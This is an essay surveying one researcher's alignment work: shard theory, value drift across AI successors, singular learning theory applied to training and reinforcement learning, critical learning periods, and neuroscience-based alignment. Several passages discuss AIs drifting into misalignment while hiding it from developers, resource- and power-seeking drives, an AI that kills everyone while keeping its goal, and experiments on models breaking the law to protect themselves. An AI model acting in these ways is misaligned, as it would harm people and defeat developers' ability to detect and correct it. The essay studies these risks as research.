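A reader, Justis, found this too strong. He objected that if an omnipotent being asked whether it should destroy everything, anyone could get that enormous decision right by saying no. Baker replied that refusing is easy because it keeps other options open. He said it would be much harder to decide whether to guarantee that humans will always exist, given a definition of "human" that seems close to the right one but may not be, and that designing a successor is more like this because the designer has to commit to something.

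Baker also worried that a few shards might hold most of the influence. Human intelligence roughly follows a bell curve, but a few people hold a large share of power and scientific citations. Baker thought shards in people were similarly unequal, with many small ones, such as an impulse to eat cake, and very few as large as the impulse to avoid death. The table shows what this would mean for an AI with 1,000 shards.

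| How influence falls | Largest shard | Ten largest together | Shard ranked 100th |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| As 1/rank | 13% | 39% | 0.13% |
| As 1/rank² | 61% | 94% | 0.006% |

If influence falls as one over rank, the other 990 shards together still hold most of it. If it falls as one over rank squared, ten shards can design the successor almost as they like. Baker had no measurements from neural networks to show which case is more realistic. Kwa lists the same danger and suggests one way it could arise. If training limits how intelligent the obedient shards become while other shards keep getting smarter, the obedient ones will eventually lose their influence.

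Finally, some values may depend on not being very intelligent. Baker thought that being made superintelligent by someone who didn't care about Baker's values would probably destroy many of them, because they are closely tied to a particular way of thinking. An agent with an explicit utility function would lose less. Baker did not think the loss was inevitable, since simply adding neurons might work, but doubted that the first AI to have really dangerous thoughts would recognize them without training. Udell saw this as a version of what shard theorists call the law school problem, in which someone enters law school to do good and comes out wanting something else. Baker mostly agreed, but noted that the danger does not require further training. One commenter argued that a rapid, permanent change of surroundings is enough to make values drift, even if the agent never modifies itself.

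Baker would not have been surprised if none of these failures happened, and he regarded them as the start of a longer list. Seth Herd, who had written about the same problem, welcomed the post because the promising approaches to aligning neural networks, including shard theory, mostly did not address whether values would last. In reply, Baker distinguished value drift from a similar-looking failure. An agent trained on an imperfect measure may seem to care less about the intended goal as it gets smarter, when its actual goal has not changed and it has become better at pursuing it.

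### Would an agent protect its own values?

Turner had given a reason for optimism in October 2022. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, on which Baker gave feedback, describes how developers might train an AI that makes lots of diamonds and keeps wanting to. Diamonds stand in for human values because they are simpler. In Turner's story the AI kills everyone, but the training still counts as a success if the AI keeps making diamonds.

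The AI first learns about the world from a large body of data, including recordings of people going towards diamonds. Developers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching chairs, sapphires or other shiny objects. Its later tasks range from mazes to chess, and each ends beside a diamond. Every reward therefore strengthens the diamond shard, while only some rewards strengthen the shards for mazes or chess. The AI also acquires shards for power and reward, and a weak one for human approval.

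Eventually the AI understands its own training well enough to predict how its values will change. If it considers a plan that would make it care less about diamonds, it foresees fewer diamonds and rejects the plan. For the same reason, it would reject a successor that it expected to act against its values. Turner thought an AI would be much better placed than human developers to keep its values stable, because it could read and edit its own network, test changes on an isolated copy and return to an earlier version if its values had shifted. Its shards would eventually settle into a single consistent set of values, because continued conflict between them would make all of their goals harder to achieve.

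A week later, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which originally posed the diamond problem, replied in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. He argued that what becomes of shards under reflection depends heavily on how the AI resolves its internal conflicts. Most people could not kill a hundred thousand others one at a time, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant strangers, or less about people close by. The stronger feeling does not always win. A person who loves mocking a rival group and feels only faint unease about it may still stop after thinking it over. Soares therefore saw no reason to expect that the diamond shard would be the one to survive, and he doubted that training would produce a proper diamond shard at all.

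Turner asked why a strong diamond shard would not bid against any set of values that led to fewer diamonds. Turner thought the love of mockery loses because it directly opposes other powerful shards, such as kindness, and is not active during reflection. A shard for diamonds and a shard for staples would only compete for materials, which they could divide. Turner still considered Soares's concern legitimate.

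Commenters on Soares's post looked for evidence in human reproduction. One asked whether people stop having children as they become smarter and more powerful, since evolution gave them many separate drives rather than a single desire to spread their genes. Another answered that more educated and richer people tend to have fewer children, and that modern technology lets them satisfy the old drives separately, with contraception or pets. The first replied that many people still want and have large families. So an old goal can weaken quickly in new conditions without disappearing. That result falls between what Turner hoped for and the worse outcome Soares expected.

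Turner's argument works only for a shard that is strong, is active when the AI makes plans about itself, and can foresee its own loss. Most of Baker's four dangers are ways one of these conditions could fail. Turner's list of the AI's problems includes a change of context that activates different shards, and an "internal coup" in which some shards suddenly rewrite the balance of power. Turner also left open how to ensure that the diamond shard protects itself from removal by other shards, and expected the story to be harder to tell for human values than for diamonds. Herd thought that this kind of stability probably extends only to an agent's most central goal. Diamonds are central in Turner's story because every reward involves them, but in Baker's story care for humans is one shard in a thousand, and the largest shards might protect themselves while discarding it.

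The order of events is just as important. One of Kwa's requirements was that predictable bargaining between shards come before unpredictable philosophical reflection. If an AI learns to inspect and preserve its values before it has thoughts that could overturn them, Turner is probably right. If those thoughts come first, its values may change before it can protect them. One commenter proposed treating reflection like any other training context and rewarding the AI whenever it reflected and concluded in favour of diamonds. That might make the diamond shard active during reflection, but the developers would need to know that the AI's stated conclusions were sincere.

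### Drift in language models

Joshua Clymer, who had led the reward-model experiment with Baker, later examined a broader version of the worry in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025). The paper considers the hypothesis that an aligned AI will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed, imperfect tests. The argument for it is that alignment is a very specific condition, so random changes should tend to destroy it, which resembles Baker's claim that most treatments of people are bad. The paper also gives a good objection, which is that an AI that drifts must hide the fact or its developers will correct it, and hidden misalignment is a very specific condition too. The argument therefore works only if there are many more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned, and as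 far as Clymer and his coauthors knew, nobody had tested this.

One simulation started with 10,000 aligned agents that differed in how likely they were to drift and how easy they were to catch. Alignment declined only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, because selection removed the agents that drifted fastest. When few of the initial agents were very stable, much more misalignment built up before the decline slowed. In a second model, each round of training against a misalignment detector corrected the AI but made the detector a little less reliable. Alignment eventually fell to zero unless weakening the detector was itself penalized.

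Clymer and colleagues also ran a small experiment that measured whether models would break the law to protect themselves. Further training produced little drift in a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model. In GPT-4o mini, misalignment rose and then fell, which the hypothesis does not predict. They noted that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained without any reward for honesty or harmlessness, produced mostly benign reasoning. They concluded that the hypothesis was probably false for the language-model agents of the time, but might describe more powerful systems better. This is only indirect evidence against Baker, because the tests looked at individual models after further training. Baker was concerned with a line of successors that each form their own idea of what caring for humans means.

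*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes an experiment closer to Baker's scenario. Six models rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions that guide a model's behaviour, and decided when to stop. Across 54 runs, the results generally depended more on which model did the rewriting than on the aim it was given, such as improvement or happiness. Gemini 3 Pro never settled and kept alternating between elaborate personas. The differences between models suggest that dispositions from earlier training can persist through this kind of self-modification. But the models changed only their instructions, so the network that had learned those dispositions stayed the same, whereas each of Baker's successors would have to learn its values again.

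## From shards to a mathematical theory of training

Baker's bidding model assigned numbers to shards that someone had already proposed, and Baker's warnings about value drift assumed an AI that already had values. Neither could show which values a given training process would produce. In late 2023, Baker began to hope that singular learning theory (SLT) could. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed SLT for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same function.

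Baker had long thought that mathematics wouldn't work for alignment, because deep learning had proved hard to explain with theory and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's approach looked too slow. Infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy's theory of agents reasoning about a world bigger than themselves, seemed to rest on too many assumptions, and at first SLT seemed to have the same fault. Baker went to a conference on SLT in Berkeley, got poor results when he tried its methods, and stopped following it for a few months. Then Nina Rimsky and Dmitry Vaintrob spent a weekend measuring a network as it learned modular addition, the arithmetic used with clocks. They found that the model's complexity rose when its loss suddenly fell, as SLT predicts. In *My hopes for alignment*, Baker called this the most beautiful verification of a theoretical prediction "in my lifetime".

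### Accuracy against complexity

SLT measures a solution's complexity with the learning coefficient, λ. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that training doesn't have to set the parameters as precisely to reach it. The volume of parameter settings with a loss within ε of the solution's loss shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^\lambda$. Halving ε leaves about one thirty-second of the volume when λ is 5, but only about a millionth when λ is 20.

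The theory describes an ideal learner that spreads its belief over all parameter settings and updates by Bayes' rule. Its belief concentrates around the solution with the lowest free energy,

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

where $n$ is the number of data points and $L$ is the average loss. The first term grows faster than the second, so a more accurate solution eventually wins, but a complex one needs more data before its accuracy pays off.

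Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.30 and λ = 5, and a complex one has a loss of 0.29 and λ = 20. Their free energies are equal when $0.01n = 15 \log n$, at about 14,400 data points. At 10,000 points, the simple solution has a free energy of 3,046 and the complex one 3,084. The probability the learner assigns to a solution falls exponentially as its free energy rises, so the simple solution is about $e^{38}$ times as probable. At 20,000 points, the complex one is about $e^{51}$ times as probable. SLT researchers call this kind of abrupt change, caused by a gradual increase in data, a phase transition.

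Baker explained the formula to the LessWrong user kave in a dialogue, *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations*. The same quantities give the learner's expected loss on new data, $L + \lambda/n$. By this measure, the complex solution in the example is better from 1,500 data points onwards. Between 1,500 and 14,400 points, the learner keeps the simple solution even though the complex one would predict better.

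### Alice and Bob

Baker hoped that SLT would eventually lead to a theorem about two learners, Alice and Bob. Each has an architecture $M$, a reward $R$ and an environment $E$, and each ends up with a system of values $V$, which need not be a utility function:

$$(M_A, R_A, E_A) \rightarrow V_A \qquad (M_B, R_B, E_B) \rightarrow V_B$$

The theorem would give the conditions under which Bob, in some further environment, tries to achieve something like what Alice tries to achieve. If Alice is a very ethical human and Bob is an AI, developers could work backwards to the reward and environment that Bob needs. Baker wanted the result to cover a wide variety of Alices, so that real humans would probably be among them.

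Baker wanted Bob to share the format of Alice's values as well as her behaviour. Suppose a person explicitly maximizes a utility function, while an AI imitates that person with a collection of shards. Both believe in souls, and they act alike until they learn that souls do not exist. The person then decides that the only hope is to escape into some other world where souls do exist. The AI, whose shards are mostly about making the people in front of it smile, decides this quest is a waste of resources. Baker also worried that even a small mismatch would compound as an AI modified itself.

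Alice's half of the theorem requires a theory of the brain. Baker's other main hope was whole brain emulation, a working digital copy of a brain, and Baker thought progress on either would reduce the need for the other. Baker gave an 80–95% chance that SLT usefully explains brains if it usefully explains neural networks, but told kave to ask again in six months because people tend to apply a pet theory to everything. Baker based the estimate mainly on how well neural networks already predict findings in neuroscience. Baker agreed with kave that the better route, in which theory and brain emulation repeatedly improve each other, looked unlikely to work.

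The theorem would also have to hold once a model starts reflecting on its own values and manipulating its training, and Baker shared the doubt that SLT would still work then. Baker's answer was to instill human-like values early, preserve them through training, and prepare the rest of the model's thinking before reflection begins. This sets a goal for the theorem but gives no method for reaching it. For changes in how an AI models the world, such as no longer including souls, Baker hoped that "meta-values", the values an agent uses to decide what to value, would carry the old values over. Baker expected meta-values to be much the same as ordinary values, and noted that people seem to come through such changes intact.

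One commenter worried that bounds from classical learning theory are mostly vacuous, like a guarantee that a classifier gets no more than 150% of its answers wrong. Baker hoped that SLT would do better, partly because its formulas are equalities. But these formulas describe an ideal learner with a great deal of data, while real training follows a single path toward lower loss. With SLT in mind, kh argued in *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* that gradient descent does not come close to finding the best parameters overall. An exact formula for the ideal learner could therefore describe a real network poorly.

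### Extending the theory to reinforcement learning

The largest gap was reinforcement learning, which SLT did not cover in 2023. Baker and kave agreed that a theory of reinforcement learning had to come before a theory of the values it produces. Baker was optimistic because similar networks succeed at both supervised and reinforcement learning, and it would be odd if the reasons differed. Baker also reasoned that a small change in the weights changes the probability of each plan only slightly, so expected reward should vary smoothly. A smooth surface can still be very steep, however, and a commenter pointed to research on "cliffs" in reward landscapes.

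David Quarel and others at Timaeus, a research group that applies SLT to alignment, presented work on this problem at the conference ILIAD 2. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals, Quarel and colleagues (2026) then proved a version of the free energy formula for reinforcement learning. They replaced loss with regret, the difference between the best achievable average reward and the agent's own, and counted episodes of experience instead of data points. The example above still works if 0.30 and 0.29 are regrets. The proof assumes that no episode can earn more than an optimal agent would expect from the same start. This assumption holds in a deterministic world that the network can master, but usually fails where chance affects the outcome.

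They tested the theory on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in an 11×11 grid. In the main runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random square in the rest. The mouse first learned to move up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the top-left corner but took the cheese if it was on the way, and finally it went straight to the cheese. The average learning coefficient over 25 networks was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. Regret fell sharply at each transition, as the theory predicts. Some runs with other settings skipped the middle phase.

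In the middle phase, the mouse resembles the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied, which was drawn to both a corner and the cheese. If training had stopped there, an observer could have concluded that the mouse had a shard for each. Elliott and colleagues point out that a designer who wanted a cheese-seeker would have called this mouse misaligned, and that a simpler solution can delay the intended one until there is enough data. They contrast this with the common assumption that training mostly refines and adds to what an agent has already learned. Shard theory relies on something like that assumption, since in its account a child's early juice shard survives and grows more sophisticated. The experiment does not refute the assumption, because the team measured the mouse's behaviour and overall complexity, and part of the old pull to the corner could remain undetected in the final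 network. The team suggests estimating the coefficient for separate parts of a network, which might reveal such remnants.

They also conjecture that seeking resources may be simpler to represent than a separate strategy for every task, so training might favour it even if it earns somewhat less reward. That would help explain why Baker expected a drive for power to reappear in each new generation of AIs. But nobody has yet worked out how real training relates to the ideal learner, and the evidence for a connection in reinforcement learning comes from one small gridworld.

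Timaeus reported at the end of 2024 that it had scaled its main SLT techniques to models with billions of parameters. Murfet and Hoogland, Baker's mentors that year, have since helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory. Resolution expects that SLT may show when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for. Baker's theorem would need both, as well as guarantees of safety for neural networks, which Resolution does not aim to prove.

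### A bet on blurred images

Baker's own experiment with SLT was about critical periods, stretches of early development when a temporary defect does lasting damage. A baby with a cataract, for example, may have weak vision in that eye for life. Achille, Rovere and Soatto, in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2019), found a similar effect in image classifiers. They trained networks first on blurred images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and then on sharp ones. Networks that trained on blurred images for too long never fully caught up. Temporarily turning the images upside down did no lasting harm.

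In *Epoch wise critical periods, and singular learning theory*, which was the application for the 2024 MATS stream, Baker repeated the blurring experiment and offered an explanation. Suppose one solution suits blurred images and another suits sharp ones. Early in training, the network's updates are noisy (the "temperature" is high), so it can move easily between the two. Over successive epochs, or passes through the data, the temperature falls and the network gets stuck in whichever solution it is in. Smaller batches of images make each update noisier, so they should keep the temperature high and delay the end of the critical period.

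kave and Baker bet $10 at even odds on whether cutting the batch size from 128 to 64 would make the critical period end later, as Baker's theory predicted. kave bet that it would. Baker bet against the theory because smaller batches mean more updates in each epoch, so common sense suggested that everything would happen sooner. Baker's first run with the smaller batches showed little sign of a change, and an attempt to speed up the code broke the original effect. With the old code restored, the kink in the accuracy curve moved from epochs 80–100 to epochs 120–160, so Baker paid. Since CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, the kink moved from roughly 35,000 updates to 110,000. A later run with batches of 256 was harder to interpret, but Baker was sure that the kink had not moved later.

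The learning coefficient was less informative. It rose as longer blurring reduced the final accuracy, and levelled off when the accuracy did, but it only loosely indicated where the critical period ended. Baker had also just found a mistake in the mathematics that reversed the predicted direction of change, so the rise is weaker evidence than the result of the bet, whose terms the two had fixed in advance. Baker acknowledged another weakness in the explanation. If there were only two solutions, accuracy should drop suddenly once the blur lasts too long, but it declined smoothly, as if there were many solutions in between.

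Baker chose the experiment as a simple case that might help extend SLT to brains and to training in which the data changes partway through. It provides no direct evidence about values, because an image classifier has none.

Later work supports the idea of temperature but suggests that the damage may not be permanent. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the effect in ResNet-18, a standard image network. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, started at 0.1 and fell by 3% per epoch. When Pawlak reset it to 0.1 after the blurred phase, the network regained most of the lost accuracy. In Baker's terms, the reset reheats the network, letting it leave the blurred solution. The recovery also suggests that epochs may act like temperature only because the learning rate falls with each one. On a common approximation, noise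 depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. Under Pawlak's schedule, halving the batch size should then delay the end of the critical period by about 23 epochs, the time the learning rate takes to halve. Baker's kink moved by 20 to 80 epochs, which is compatible with this if Baker used the same schedule.

Pawlak also blurred only some of the categories. The network then confused the blurred categories with the clean ones. Good overall accuracy could hide this error, and resetting the learning rate did less to fix it.

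Critical periods can occur even in simple networks. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* reports them in networks whose layers only multiply and add. These networks are also singular, since many combinations of layers give the same overall function. But critical periods are not inevitable. Constantinescu et al. (2025), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, found one in language learning only after they deliberately made their models less adaptable partway through training. Baker could not predict when a critical period occurs. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) proposes doing so by tracking how far each layer's weights have turned from their starting direction. It aims to find the epochs in which costly training methods do the most good, and using those methods only in those epochs cut training costs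 by a factor of up to 2.5. These may not be the same epochs in which blurring does lasting harm.

### Reading values from the brain

Baker argued for studying Alice directly in *Neuroscience and Alignment*. Developers might try to give an AI human values, make it accept correction, or keep it under control regardless of its goals. Baker preferred the first because the human brain is already a working example of a system with human values. Researchers could study it scientifically without first settling what values are. Brains and neural networks also seem to work on similar principles, so findings about the brain might carry over to AI.

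Baker hoped that the brain has fairly separate mechanisms that hold or generate values. If it does not, and human morality depends on the whole brain, Baker argued that other ways of teaching an AI human values would also fail because they leave out some of the necessary computation, so neuroscience would be needed either way. The argument for the second case is weaker, because people often predict a friend's moral judgments well without simulating the friend's brain, and an AI might likewise learn a good approximation of human morality from what people say and do. Baker could answer that an approximation may break down in new situations, but that claim needs more support than the brain's complexity.

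One commenter objected that the brain's moral reasoning is aligned with human values only as a puddle is aligned with its hole, because social life and biological limits such as brain size continually shape it. In a brain 357 times larger, the same reasoning might no longer be aligned. Baker replied that even if something were lost, most people would find it hard to lose the drive not to kill their friends and family for something meaningless. Baker thought that finding out what determines a person's values might be difficult, but considered it a technical problem that can be solved without working out what justice is.

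This reply sets a low bar, since it allows an AI to lose many other values, as Baker had feared when writing about value drift. An AI that kept only the drive not to kill people would be much like Baker's partly aligned one. Another commenter doubted that researchers could avoid the philosophy, since anyone looking for values in a brain must first decide what would count as one. Baker thought neuroscientists could start from such high-level questions and work down, and that this kind of research was underrated. The commenter replied that this amounted to solving the hard conceptual problem directly.

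### Interpretability aimed at values

Baker applied the same preference to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. In its transformer circuits work, Anthropic explored language models in general, and papers that used interpretability to make models more capable seemed to Baker to build on that work. The shard theorists looked only for values and arrived at activation additions, the kind of change that Mini and colleagues made to the maze network's internal activity. Baker knew of no other new alignment method that had come out of interpretability. Baker explained the difference by arguing that making models more capable is easier than aligning them, so researchers who gather whatever is easiest to find will mostly gather results that help with capabilities.

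Two cases are not much evidence for a rule, and Baker said someone should compare them more carefully. Baker also accepted that general discoveries could help with alignment, such as a solution to superposition, the way networks pack many concepts into the same neurons. Baker expected such a solution to do more harm than good overall, but thought it would look better if very powerful AI was close, because the benefits for alignment would come early. Baker advised researchers to publish selectively.

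SLT is also a general theory, so the argument applies to Baker's own plan. Baker told kave that only a few "true believers" would develop SLT while it was still general, and that they could then direct it towards values. But so far, extending SLT to reinforcement learning has produced general results about reward and complexity, which anyone training an agent could use.

In a later short post on LessWrong, Baker recalled that just after ChatGPT became popular, people compared many explicit frameworks for understanding language models, including shard theory. Baker thought these conversations had largely stopped, but said this impression might come from having moved to different work among different people. Baker did not know whether the change was good or bad, but sometimes felt nostalgic for those conversations.
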